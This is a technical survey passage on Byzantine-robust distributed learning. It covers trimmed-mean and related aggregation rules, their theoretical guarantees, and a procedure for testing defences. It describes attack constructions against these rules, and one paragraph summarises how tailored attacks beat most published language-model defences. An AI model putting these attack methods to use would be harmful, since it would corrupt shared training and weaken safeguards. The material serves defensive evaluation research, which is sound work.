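In *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) applied the trimmed mean to a market game. Parent companies own subsidiaries that decide how much of each product to send to each market, and prices fall as total supply rises. The subsidiaries can't see everyone's decisions, so they exchange estimates and trim the ones they receive. They seek a Nash equilibrium, in which no company can gain by changing only its own decisions.

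The smaller test had 15 subsidiaries, one of them Byzantine, on a fully connected network. The larger test had 100 companies, 10 of them Byzantine. The table shows the four attacks.

| Attack | 15 subsidiaries | 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise around the average of honest neighbours | variance 10 | variance 5 |
| Maximum value | 10,000 | 100 |
| Sign flip of the average of honest neighbours | × −1 | × −0.5 |
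| Copy of a random honest agent's message | × −100 | × −100 |

All the attacks except the maximum-value attack use current honest values. Liu and colleagues report that regret and the amount by which the companies exceeded the markets' capacity both grew sublinearly under every attack.

This evidence is better than one might expect from such crude attacks, because the maximum-value attack is already the strongest possible upward push on the trimmed mean in one round. But it tests only one pattern of signs, with every coordinate going up, and it gives every receiver the same value. The copying attack also differs from the mimic attack, because it multiplies the copied message by −100.

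Sublinear growth is also hard to recognise in a short run. In the example with seven workers, regret under the constant attack grows more and more slowly for about 18 rounds and almost stops, which looks like successful learning. It then climbs again and never stops. Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't remove this doubt, because it requires two step sizes whose product shrinks faster than 1/t³. With steps that small, an agent's decisions barely change after a few rounds, whether or not anyone attacks.

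(The larger test also breaks one of the method's own assumptions. One group of 55 companies contained 6 attackers, but the budget for each group was 3. The trimming could still work if no company heard from more than 3 of them.)

In November 2026, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression*, tested the trimmed mean and the median on a classification method for data in which only a few of many features matter. In their simulations, 10% or 20% of the workers were Byzantine and used one of three attacks:

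- **Gaussian:** they sent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 10.
- **Omniscient:** they multiplied their own gradient by −5.
- **Bit-flip:** they multiplied the first ten coordinates of their own gradient by −10.

Despite its name, the omniscient attack doesn't require the attacker to know anyone else's gradient. In all the simulations, the error fell quickly and then levelled off, and the two robust rules performed about equally well.

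Wang and colleagues also used 67,557 positions from the board game Connect-4, where the task is to predict the game's result. With ten workers, two of them Byzantine, accuracy was 66.8% before the workers exchanged any gradients. It fell to 26.8% with plain averaging and rose to 75.1% with either robust rule. A model trained on all the data in one place reached 74.5%.

Plain averaging collapsed under the attack, so a defence was necessary. But both robust rules did slightly better than the model trained without attackers, so the attack did them no visible harm. This result can't show how much accuracy they would lose to a stronger attack. Wang and colleagues describe it as evidence from "one data set and one attack construction".

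Sending a constant value would probably have been a harder test than the omniscient attack. Each worker computes its gradient on the same local data in every round, and near the end of training that gradient mostly reflects chance features of the worker's sample. Two attackers that flip such gradients push in the same direction in only about half of the coordinates and largely cancel each other in the rest. If both sent 1000 everywhere, they would push together in every coordinate and every round.

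### Where adapting pays

**Distance filters** give the clearest advantage to an adaptive attacker. Suppose a receiver's farthest honest neighbour is 3 away in the first round, and this distance halves each round as the agents come to agree. An attacker who stays just inside that distance can send offsets of almost 3, then 1.5, then 0.75 and so on, for a total of almost 6. A constant offset works only until the distance drops below it. An offset of 2.9 gets through once and one of 1.4 gets through twice, and no constant offset can total more than 3. A constant value of 1000 never gets through. When agents train on different data, the distance between them eventually stops shrinking, and a constant offset smaller than the remaining distance can keep working.

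When there are several receivers, attackers can benefit from sending each one a different message, which isn't quite the same as adapting. In the nine-agent example, the messages that kept the two groups apart never changed, but the attackers had to know which group each agent belonged to. If the groups shift during training, the attackers have to track the changes.

**Many coordinates** give the attacker a choice of signs, and some combinations do far more harm than others. Take a model with two parameters and the loss

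x²/2 + 0.9xy + y²/2

and suppose the attackers can shift the server's estimate by 1 in each coordinate. If they push both parameters the same way, the loss settles 0.53 above its minimum. If they push them in opposite directions, it settles 10 above, because the loss is much flatter in that direction. A model with 20 parameters has over a million combinations of signs. An attacker who knows the loss can choose a good combination before training and never change it, so what pays here is knowledge of the problem. Responding from round to round helps only if the best combination changes, as it may in a neural network.

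With **a changing target**, a constant attack can reduce the model's error some of the time. In one example, all seven workers' preferred values rise by 0.2 per round for a long time, then fall by 0.2 per round for equally long, and so on. With a step size of 0.1, the model trails the best value by 2 even without an attack. Attackers who always send 1000 hold the model down by 1, so it trails by 3 while the target rises but by only 1 while it falls. Attackers who oppose whatever the honest workers are doing make it trail by 3 in both directions. Ignoring the turning points, the average extra loss per round is 2 without an attack, 2.5 with the constant attack and 4.5 with the adaptive one, so the adaptive attack adds five times as much loss as the constant one.

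Experiments have barely tested this case. Liu, Tang and Mei simulated 50 agents tracking a moving target while an attacker altered messages on some of the links. Each agent had some links known to be safe, and it accepted a message from any other link only if every coordinate lay within the range of the values from the safe links. The false messages were random vectors of four numbers, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 5. Once the safe values agree to within 0.1 in each coordinate, such a vector has about a four-in-a-billion chance of being accepted. The target also slowed quickly, and by the tenth round it moved less than 0.02 per round in any coordinate.

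Their theorem covers every possible false message, including adaptive ones, but it requires the target's movement per round to shrink faster than the step size. Under that condition, the lag that gave the adaptive attacker its advantage disappears.

The choice of attack also matters less over time when honest agents are estimating fixed quantities and their estimates keep improving. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) studies agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown average payoffs and use a trimmed mean to combine one another's estimates. As the honest agents gather observations, their estimates become more accurate and the bias that Byzantine agents can cause shrinks to zero. Each honest agent's regret is never worse than if it had learned alone with UCB1, a standard method for such problems.

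## What do robustness theorems guarantee against this attacker?

Unlike an experiment, a theorem can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Most theorems about training with a server rely on one inequality, which limits how far the server's estimate can be from the average of the honest messages.

### One inequality for every attack

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call an aggregation rule F **(f, κ)-robust** (f is their letter for the budget b) if

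‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − b)) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

for any n vectors and any choice of n − b honest ones among them. The sum runs over the honest vectors and x̄ is their average, so the squared error is at most κ times the honest variance. The honest values 1 to 7 have a variance of 4. Two attackers who send 1000 raise the trimmed mean from 4 to 5, a squared error of 1, or a quarter of the variance.

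The inequality holds for any n vectors and in every round, so it covers even omniscient attackers who plan ahead, as long as at most b workers are Byzantine.

No rule can have a κ below b/(n − 2b). Suppose that n − b workers send 0 and the other b send 1. If the b workers that sent 1 are Byzantine, the honest workers have zero variance and the rule has to return 0. But the Byzantine workers could equally be b of those that sent 0. The honest average is then b/(n − b), and the rule still returns 0, so its squared error is b/(n − 2b) times the honest variance. With two attackers among nine workers, the bound is 0.4.

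For the trimmed mean, *Fixing by Mixing* gives κ as b/(n − 2b) · (1 + b/(n − 2b)), up to constants. The range result gives a tighter bound. In each coordinate, the trimmed mean is at most the average of the n − 2b highest honest values. If that average is d above the honest mean, the b lowest honest values must average d(n − 2b)/b below it. The honest values then have a variance of at least d²(n − 2b)/b, so d² is at most b/(n − 2b) times the variance. The same argument applies when the trimmed mean is below the honest mean. Summing over coordinates gives κ = b/(n − 2b) exactly, and no rule can have a smaller κ.

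The table shows κ for 100 workers. The values for the other rules come from *Fixing by Mixing* and leave out constants.

| Rule | 1 Byzantine | 20 Byzantine | 40 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.01 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Krum | 1.01 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Median, geometric median | 1.02 | 1.78 | 9 |

With a single attacker, the bound for the trimmed mean is about a hundred times smaller than the bound for Krum, which returns only one worker's message.

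### The error that training can't remove

A bound on one estimate becomes a bound on training through a short calculation. Let g be the average honest gradient, R the server's estimate of it, and L a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. With a step size of 1/L,

new loss ≤ old loss − (‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖²) / (2L)

The loss is therefore sure to fall as long as the honest gradient is longer than the server's error. If the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds G², the squared error is at most κG², and progress is guaranteed only until ‖g‖² has fallen to κG². The server can't see g, so it outputs the model at which its own estimate was shortest. After T rounds, Allouah and colleagues guarantee that this model satisfies

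‖g‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T

where Δ is how far the starting loss was above its minimum. More training shrinks only the second term. The first comes from lasting differences between the workers' data, which momentum can't remove.

In the example where seven workers' data are best fit by parameter values of 1 to 7, the honest gradients have a variance of 4 at every parameter value. With κ = 0.4, the loss must fall whenever the parameter is more than √1.6 ≈ 1.26 from the optimum. The worst attack holds it 1 away from the optimum, so the theoretical bound is close to the actual worst case here.

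A better algorithm wouldn't remove the error. Suppose seven of nine workers behave as if their data favour 0 and two as if theirs favour 7. If the two are lying, the best parameter is 0. If they are honest and two of the other seven are lying, the best parameter is 2. The workers send the same messages in every round in both cases, so the server's output is at least 1 away from the best parameter in at least one case. Records of past behaviour, which can expose attackers who imitate random noise, can't help here because each worker behaves consistently.

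The assumption of a fixed G fails for some very simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two workers who fit a line y = θx to one data point each, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their gradients are θ and 0, with a variance of θ²/4, which grows without limit. They therefore allow the variance to grow with the average gradient:

variance of honest gradients ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

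The line-fitting example satisfies this with G = 0 and B = 1. Under the new assumption, the breakdown point falls from 1/2 to

1 / (2 + B²)

For B = 1 this is one third, as a small example shows. Of nine workers, three have the loss (x − z)²/2, three have x²/2, and three have a loss that doesn't depend on x, so their gradients are always zero. The best x is z if the second group is Byzantine and 0 if the first group is. The server sees the same messages in both cases, and z can be arbitrarily large. The third group is honest in both cases, but its zero gradients don't help the server tell them apart.

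Below the breakdown point, Allouah and colleagues proved that every algorithm can still be left with a loss above the minimum by at least

(1/(8μ)) · b / (n − (2 + B²)b) · G²

where μ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. The matching guarantee, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, restate it, requires κB² < 1 and leaves a squared gradient of κG²/(1 − κB²). With κ = b/(n − 2b), the condition becomes b/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the remaining squared gradient becomes b/(n − (2 + B²)b) · G². So when workers send full gradients, the ordinary trimmed mean works right up to the breakdown point, and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible.

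This may not help much if B is large. For convex losses, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 is always a safe value, where L_max is the largest curvature of any worker's loss. If L_max is ten times μ, then B² = 19 and the guarantee ends at one Byzantine worker in 21. The real limit may be higher, because the theorem concerns the worst problem with a given B. When Allouah and colleagues trained a linear model with three Byzantine workers among ten and one data point per honest worker, a defence based on the trimmed mean withstood all four attacks they tried.

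### What a network needs

An agent on a network needs at least 2b + 1 incoming neighbours for trimming to be useful. If it has only 2b, b of them may send values above its own and b may send values below, in which case it discards them all.

Having enough neighbours doesn't ensure that information spreads. The usual condition, which *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cites from LeBlanc and colleagues, is called **r-robustness**. Take any two separate, non-empty groups of agents. In at least one of the groups, some agent must have at least r neighbours outside its own group. Many guarantees for trimming require r = 2b + 1. Up to b of those outside neighbours may be Byzantine, and the filter may cut another b, but at least one honest outside value gets through. Two groups therefore can't both ignore the rest of the network forever. (Setting one agent against all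 the others gives the minimum of 2b + 1 neighbours.)

In a network of nine agents who all hear one another, the smaller of any two disjoint groups has at most four members, each with at least five neighbours outside the group. The network is therefore 5-robust, which is enough for b = 2. It would have to be 7-robust for b = 3, when three attackers kept two groups of honest agents apart forever. The earlier network of two groups of ten joined by a single link fails even for b = 1, although every agent has at least nine neighbours, because no agent has more than one neighbour in the other group.

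An operator of a large network may be unable to check this condition. Checking it is coNP-complete, so no known efficient method works for every network.

Gaucher and colleagues use a condition that is easier to compute. The **algebraic connectivity** μ₂ of the honest agents' network is the eigenvalue that belongs to the Fiedler vector, so it is small if the network has a weak connection. Let b be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest agent. Their goal is still only a smaller average squared distance to the honest mean. They proved that if

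2b ≥ μ₂

no algorithm can promise even this for every network with those values of b and μ₂. Giving each agent more honest neighbours doesn't help unless it also raises μ₂.

If every agent hears every other agent and all links have weight 1, μ₂ equals the number of honest agents. Honest agents must then outnumber Byzantine ones by more than two to one, which is the one-third limit from the Byzantine generals problem.

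Known practical rules need better-connected networks than this. The table compares their requirements, and the last column uses the network of two groups of 13 from the MNIST tests, where μ₂ = 16.

| Rule | Requirement | Byzantine share if everyone hears everyone | Byzantine neighbours allowed when μ₂ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 2b < μ₂ | below 1/3 | 7 |
| CS₊ | 4b < μ₂ | below 1/5 | 3 |
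| Distance-based trimming | 8b < μ₂ | below 1/9 | 1 |

The MNIST tests used up to 11 Byzantine neighbours per honest agent, so most of them went beyond what the theorems cover. Gaucher and colleagues found a clipping rule that reaches the limit of 2b < μ₂, but using it requires knowing which agents are honest. It is still an open question whether a practical rule can do the same.

Their impossibility result doesn't mean that every network with 2b ≥ μ₂ fails. In the network of two triangles joined by one link, μ₂ is only 0.44, so μ₂ alone can't justify any guarantee against a single Byzantine neighbour. A particular rule might still do well there, and a proof based on another property of the network might show it.

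The guarantee can also get worse with repetition. Suppose 20 honest agents use CS₊, and each hears all the others and two Byzantine agents. One round is guaranteed to reduce their average squared error to at most 40% of its starting value, but each round may also shift the average of their values. The bounds on these shifts form a geometric series, and after many rounds their sum allows the agents to agree on a value 1.7 standard deviations from the correct one. An agent that had never communicated would typically be only one standard deviation away.

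### Regret that never stops growing

In online learning, an error that training can't remove adds to regret in every round. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* proves that with a server and a robust rule such as the trimmed mean, regret after T rounds is at most a constant times T, plus smaller terms. The constant is proportional to the honest agents' disagreement, and in one example regret does grow linearly.

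Two honest participants have losses (w − σ)²/2 and (w + σ)²/2, so the best decision is w = 0. Training starts at w = σ. The Byzantine participant sends σ in every round, the first participant also sends σ because it is already at its own optimum, and the server's geometric median stays at σ. The average honest loss is σ² per round instead of the σ²/2 it would be at w = 0, so regret grows by σ²/2 every round. The median and the trimmed mean with b = 1 give the same result.

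The attacker only has to send a constant value, and the honest losses never change. The theorem allows for an adversarial environment, but the example needs only two participants who prefer different values. The server can't rule out that the participant at −σ is lying and that σ is the right answer, so under any algorithm its regret grows by at least σ²/8 per round on average, either in that case or in the original one.

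Sublinear regret is possible again if the honest participants' losses are independent draws from one distribution. The losses then differ only by noise, which momentum averages out. The same study proves that regret, measured against the best decision for that distribution, can grow as slowly as log T.

### Performance on new data

The theorems about training error concern the loss on the workers' own data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines how much attackers can damage performance on new data. It compares Byzantine workers with poisoned workers, which follow the algorithm but use false data chosen before training starts. Earlier theory gave similar training guarantees against both.

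Their measure is **stability**, the amount by which a model's loss on any example can change when someone replaces a single honest training sample. An unstable algorithm depends heavily on accidents of its sample, and those accidents don't recur in new data. The rule they studied, SMEA, averages the n − b messages that vary least. (In one dimension, it picks the set with the smallest variance.)

Their attack is adaptive in the full sense. Suppose 15 workers include five Byzantine ones, and each honest worker has one sample. Five honest workers always send 1 and the other five always send −1, so the honest average is 0. The attack then works as follows:

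1. The Byzantine workers all send 2. The ten messages with the smallest variance are now the five 2s and the five 1s, so SMEA discards every −1 and returns 1.5.
2. The Byzantine workers also watch the honest average. If someone replaces one sample so that a worker sends 0 instead of 1, the average drops to −0.1.
3. That drop is their signal to send an enormous number instead. SMEA discards it, keeps all ten honest messages and returns −0.1.

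Changing one sample moves the estimate from 1.5 to −0.1 in every round. Workers with poisoned data can't copy this attack, because their data must produce gradients no larger than an honest worker's could be, and they can't change the data after seeing what the others send.

For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues proved that if b of n workers are Byzantine, and b is at least a third of n, they can add instability of order √(b/(n − 2b)). The same number of poisoned workers can add only order b/(n − b). In some learning problems, the error on new data differs accordingly, by a factor of about 2 when a third of the workers are Byzantine and by more as their share approaches a half. The evidence for smaller shares is a simulation with 15 workers, in which the Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst poisoning at every number of attackers from one to seven.

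The proof of the lower bound covers only SMEA, but the idea carries over to the trimmed mean in this example. With b = 5, five Byzantine workers who send 1000 make the estimate 1. If they switch to −1000 at the signal, the estimate becomes −1. Changing one sample therefore moves the estimate by 2, compared with at most 0.2 under any fixed poisoned data. An operator could narrow the gap by making each worker prove cryptographically that its update comes from data it committed to beforehand, which would limit a Byzantine worker to poisoning its data.

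### Mixing and clipping before aggregation

**Nearest-neighbour mixing**, the method that gives *Fixing by Mixing* its name, replaces each message with the average of its n − b nearest messages, itself included. The server then applies an ordinary robust rule. If the honest values are the integers 1 to 7 and the attacker sends two messages of 1000, mixing changes every honest value to 4 and each 1000 to 289.3. The trimmed mean is then 4, compared with 5 without mixing.

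The result is different if the attackers are careful and both send 6.9. Mixing then leaves three values near 3.99, one at 4.83 and five at 5.54. The trimmed mean of these values is 5.09, slightly worse than the 4.98 without mixing, while Krum's output improves from 6 to 5.54. This fits the theory, in which mixing improves κ for rules like Krum and the median, whose κ otherwise doesn't shrink when there are few attackers. The trimmed mean already has the best possible κ, so mixing can't improve its worst case.

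Averaging messages in random groups, as He and colleagues do, also reduces the variance among honest messages, but only on average over the random draws. Nearest-neighbour mixing reduces it every time, so its guarantee is deterministic, but the server has to compare every pair of messages.

**Adaptive robust clipping**, or ARC, shortens the longest gradients before the server mixes or trims them. It takes the k longest, where

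k = ⌊2(b/n)(n − b)⌋

and shortens each to the length of the next longest. With one attacker among 11 workers, k = 1, so the server cuts the longest gradient down to the length of the second longest. Allouah and colleagues proved that this at most triples κ. A fixed length limit offers no such guarantee. If every honest worker sends 10 and the limit is 2, the server returns 2, although the honest workers agreed perfectly.

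ARC makes the theoretical guarantee slightly worse, but it greatly improved accuracy in the experiments. Ten honest workers and one attacker trained on MNIST, and the server mixed the gradients before taking their trimmed mean. Allouah and colleagues recorded the model's best accuracy during training under each of five attacks and reported the lowest of the five. When the workers' data were extremely different, this accuracy was close to 15% without ARC and above 85% with it. The table shows results on CIFAR10 with one attacker among 17 workers.

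| Rule after mixing | Data differ: without ARC | With ARC | Data differ more: without ARC | With ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| No attacker, plain averaging | 76.5% | – | 70% | – |

ARC probably works because the server's estimate is never longer than the longest honest gradient. A single bad round therefore can't move the model far, and the model keeps the benefit of a good starting point. When Allouah and colleagues multiplied the starting parameters by five, ARC's advantage disappeared, and accuracy was around 10% with or without it. None of the five attacks was designed to target ARC, so an attacker who exploits the new threshold might do better.

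### Honest agents on unreliable links

Two other defences promise much more by assuming that every agent is honest and only the messages between them can change.

**Two-hop cross-checking** restores the message relaying that is part of the Byzantine generals solution but that gossip methods leave out. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to agents that learn by trial and error to act as a team. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, who pass them on. The receiver accepts them only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes.

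Suppose an attacker can alter one transmission per step, and two agents have three separate routes of at most two links between them. At least two true copies and at most one false copy arrive, so requiring two identical copies ensures that only the true message is accepted. In general, if the attacker can alter F transmissions, connected pairs need r > 2F routes and the threshold is r − F. All other pairs must have at most r − 2F − 1 routes, so that false copies can't bring their count up to the threshold. A computer can check these conditions in time proportional to n³.

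Because the agents accept no false values, they converge to the same limits as without an attack. In simulations, ten agents learned to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker altered one or two transmissions per step. Unlike trimming, cross-checking matched the rewards of a team that was not attacked. The simulations tested only a positive offset, but the proof for cross-checking covers any alteration. The assumption that the agents are honest is a much more serious limitation, because a Byzantine agent can pass the check by sending the same false value to every other agent, so that all the copies agree.

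**Trusted links** supply the values that Liu, Tang and Mei's filter uses to screen all other messages. Each agent replaces every message that passes the filter with the nearest weighted average of the trusted values. A false message can therefore change how much weight the agent gives to true values, but its content never enters the model. A correction stops these changing weights from favouring some agents' losses over others.

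The method achieves sublinear regret even when the best decision it is compared against can change every round, provided that decision moves slowly enough. The linear bound for systems with a server relies on a participant who lies about its own loss. This setting has no such participant, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The safe links must also be able to connect the whole network over time, so the agents could learn without the other links, which only speed up learning. In a test with two groups of five agents, where a safe link between the groups opened once every 20 rounds, the other links cut the rounds needed to reach given levels of regret by an average of 41% or 58%, depending on how agents estimated their gradients. The gain was modest on random networks.

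### Budgets, constants and accuracy

No guarantee for trimming holds if there are more than b attackers, but setting b high to be safe weakens the guarantee. With nine workers, the trimmed mean's κ is 0.14 for b = 1, 0.4 for b = 2, 1 for b = 3 and 4 for b = 4. At b = 4 the trimmed mean is the median, and its guarantee allows an error of two standard deviations of the honest workers' values.

Constants can also make a guarantee useless. For mixing followed by the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median or Multi-Krum, the proven bound is

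κ ≤ (8b/(n − b)) · (1 + (1 + b/(n − 2b))²)

With nine workers and b = 2, this is 6.8, about 17 times the value for the trimmed mean alone. In the example where workers favour values from 1 to 7, the bound guarantees progress only while the parameter is more than 5.2 from the optimum at 4. The model could therefore end up below 1 or above 7, which is worse than what any worker would have chosen alone. Theorists still call such a rule optimal because its bound grows with b and n at the best possible rate, regardless of the constant factor.

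Allouah and colleagues also proved that ARC can beat the usual lower bound on error if the starting gradients are small. But the proof applies only when the number of attackers falls in a narrow range just below the breakdown point, and that range is guaranteed to contain a whole number only if the system has more than 5,600 workers. Their experiments used about 11 to 37 workers, so the large accuracy gains there must have another cause or need a much stronger proof to explain them.

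Finally, a model with a small gradient can still be poor, because neural networks have many points where the average gradient is nearly zero, and some of them are bad solutions. The guarantee may not apply to the MNIST runs that ended near 15%. With one attacker among 11 workers, the proven κ for mixing and trimming is 1.79, so the condition κB² < 1 requires B² below 0.56, and B² may well be higher when workers' data differ as much as they did in those runs. Allouah and colleagues concede that their rule has the same worst-case guarantee with and without ARC, even though its accuracy in practice is "drastically different".

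## What should a robustness claim be tested against?

A defence's robustness is its performance under the worst attack that the threat model allows. A theorem gives a lower bound on robustness, but this bound is often too loose to be useful, so most claims rest on experiments. Experiments give only an upper bound. If researchers test a defence against ten attacks, its robustness can't be better than the worst of the ten results and may be far worse.

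In the example where seven workers' data favour values of 1 to 7, testing the trimmed mean only with zeros, a plain sign flip and random noise reveals almost no lasting damage. Adding a constant 1000 to the tests reveals an error of 1. The theorem allows at most 1.26, so the tester knows that no attack can do much more damage. For a neural network, the gap between the guaranteed limit and the worst error found is usually much wider.

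### Lessons from adversarial examples

Researchers learned to distrust tests against lists of attacks while studying adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a trained classifier misclassify them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the designers change the defence, they need to test it against a new attack constructed for the new version.

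Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, they got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, which came from leading conferences. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools.

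The same thing happened with defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve defences. For most of them, the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but those tests had used fixed collections of known attack texts, or general search methods with little computing power. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two of them, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the tailored attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

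These success rates are weak evidence about trimming. An attacker can try thousands of messages on a chatbot and keep the one that works, but gets only one attempt at a training run and has to rehearse on a simulation. For trimming, unlike those defences, the largest possible push in one round is also known exactly, so a tester can check part of the attack against it. But reviews of distributed learning have found many tests with the same mistake.

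### What audits of published defences found

*On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that proposed defences. Almost 40% tested only against naive attacks such as random noise, flipped signs and flipped labels. Close to half gave all clients similar data, which makes false updates easier to spot. About 30% based most of their conclusions on MNIST alone.

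MNIST turns out to be a very forgiving test. Khan and colleagues ran the Trim attack against the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious, and measured the model's accuracy:

| Dataset | No attack | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% |
| CIFAR10 | 82% | 50% |

A paper that used only the first row would report that trimming nearly solves the problem.

Two of the four reviewers, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had designed one of the strong attacks that they fault others for leaving out. The results in the table don't depend on their attack, since the Trim attack comes from a different group.

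Some of the faults they found make attacks look too strong. About 40% of the papers used a slow training method, in which each client takes a single gradient step per round. The original paper on the FedRecover defence used this method for 2,000 rounds on MNIST and reported that the Trim attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues let clients take several steps per round and reached 98.7% in 50 rounds, and the attack then lowered accuracy by only 2 points. A slow baseline gives the attacker more time and makes a new defence look more necessary than it is. However, a short run hides attacks that build up over many rounds, so it is a fair test only of a system that would stop training that early.

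FedRecover is meant to repair a model after an attack. The server removes the clients it has identified as malicious and retrains the model, estimating most of the honest clients' updates from stored records instead of requesting them again. It worked well on MNIST. On FEMNIST, when the server had missed half the attackers and wrongly removed half the honest clients, the repaired model reached 59% accuracy, compared with 82% for training with honest clients only.

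Two years later, in *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) designed an attack specifically against the defence FLDetector. In FLDetector, the server predicts each client's next update from the client's last one and the change in the model, and removes clients whose updates are far from the prediction. The attackers make the same prediction, add a small perturbation, and send the result. Khan and colleagues tested the attack on four datasets with two training methods and four proportions of malicious clients. FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 of the 32 combinations and all of them in 20. It also removed up to 62% of the honest clients.

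Eight of those 20 complete failures were on FEMNIST, where FLDetector had also missed every attacker under the ordinary Trim attack, so they aren't evidence that adapting helped. The results table also lists detection rates but not the accuracy lost, and an attacker who stays very close to the prediction may do little damage. The results are therefore good evidence that attackers can fool the detector, but weaker evidence about how much that matters.

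The audits have the same limitation as the papers they criticise. Their tests of the trimmed mean used two ready-made attacks, neither of which plans over many rounds, so 50% on CIFAR10 is also only an upper bound.

### Current practice

Recent papers usually test against two to five attacks, most often the small shift of Baruch and colleagues and some form of reversed gradient. Some papers fit the scale of the attack to the defence, but others don't.

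Gupta and colleagues tune their attacks to the trimmed mean. They use the small shift and the reversed average, scaled to move the server's estimate as far as possible from the honest average. Against this rule, the search should turn the reversed average into something close to the Trim attack, and the small shift into a constant upward push in every coordinate. Together these attacks are fairly strong, but they cover only two patterns of signs. Gupta and colleagues describe this tuning for their own algorithm but not for the algorithm they compare it with. That algorithm did worse, even though the attacks on it may have been untuned and so easier to withstand.

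Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness*, fix the scale in advance. Three of their 20 workers on MNIST are Byzantine, and the small shift always uses z = 1, or one standard deviation. If the honest values follow a bell curve, this achieves nearly all of the possible push against the median but only about two-thirds of it against a trimmed mean that cuts three values per side. They also run flipped gradients, flipped labels, and an attack they call Mimic, in which the attackers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest average. (This isn't the mimic attack in which attackers copy an honest worker, so the name of an attack is no substitute for its formula.)

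Testing at a fixed scale can even rank defences in the wrong order. Suppose the honest values are again 1 to 7, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and there are two attackers. With z = 1, both send 6.

| Rule | Estimate with z = 1 | Highest estimate with a tuned scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 4.44 | unlimited |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 4.57 | unlimited |
| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 4.8 | 5 |

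In the middle column, having no defence gives the best result, and a budget that is too small does better than one that is large enough. The order is reversed in the right-hand column.

How the defender's settings are chosen matters too. Gupta and colleagues chose their learning rates with no attackers present. Bolatov and colleagues tuned theirs "individually for each configuration". If a configuration includes the attack, those learning rates were tuned against an attack that a real operator wouldn't know about.

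Public libraries have made it easier to run the standard attacks. Blades, ByzFL and FLPoison all simulate training with a central server and include common attacks and robust rules, such as the trimmed mean. ByzFL also has versions of the small shift and the reversed average that search for the scale. Shared code saves work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) mentions a team that spent five times longer rebuilding other people's defences than attacking them, and Khan and colleagues had to rebuild FedRecover because they couldn't get the code. But a library can only supply attacks that someone has already written, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Anyone testing gossip will also need attacks that send each neighbour something different.

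### A test procedure

The attacks and failures in the literature suggest seven things to do.

1. Attack the exact rule, including any momentum, mixing or clipping that comes before it. Small differences matter, as they did between the two rules that both go by the name "trimmed mean".

2. Optimise for each receiver and, where the rule works by coordinate, for each coordinate. A single scale for everybody wastes much of the attack.

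3. Search over both scale and direction. The search needs a measure of success. Distance from the honest average is convenient, but the experiments of Fang and colleagues showed that it can be a poor guide to harm. Tramèr and colleagues warn that with the wrong measure, even a perfect search may find an attack that fails. It is better to use distance to produce a few candidates and then train a model under each.

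4. Plan over many rounds. At least one attack should keep the same direction for the whole run, and at least one should behave well first and strike later. The run should be long enough for the damage to level off.

5. Vary the attackers' positions on a network. Random placement is a weak test. The tester should also spread attackers out for maximum reach, and crowd them around one agent to exceed its budget.

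6. Exceed the budget. The operator's guess about the number of attackers may be wrong, and it matters whether one extra attacker costs a few points of accuracy or the whole model. The aircraft-engine experiment was useful mainly because it went this far.

7. Vary the heterogeneity. Khan and colleagues (in their 2025 paper) trained on pictures of clothing with the trimmed mean and made the clients' data more and more different. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, going from 88% to 86%. Under the Trim attack it fell from 80% to 59%, and under the stronger attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr it ended at 51%.

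The way data are divided among clients matters, as does how much the data differ between clients. A popular method, from Fang and colleagues, sorts clients into groups and gives clients in the same group similar data. With this method, accuracy under the Trim attack fell only to 75%. Khan and colleagues recommend drawing a separate random mix of classes for each client instead, because it looks more like real data.

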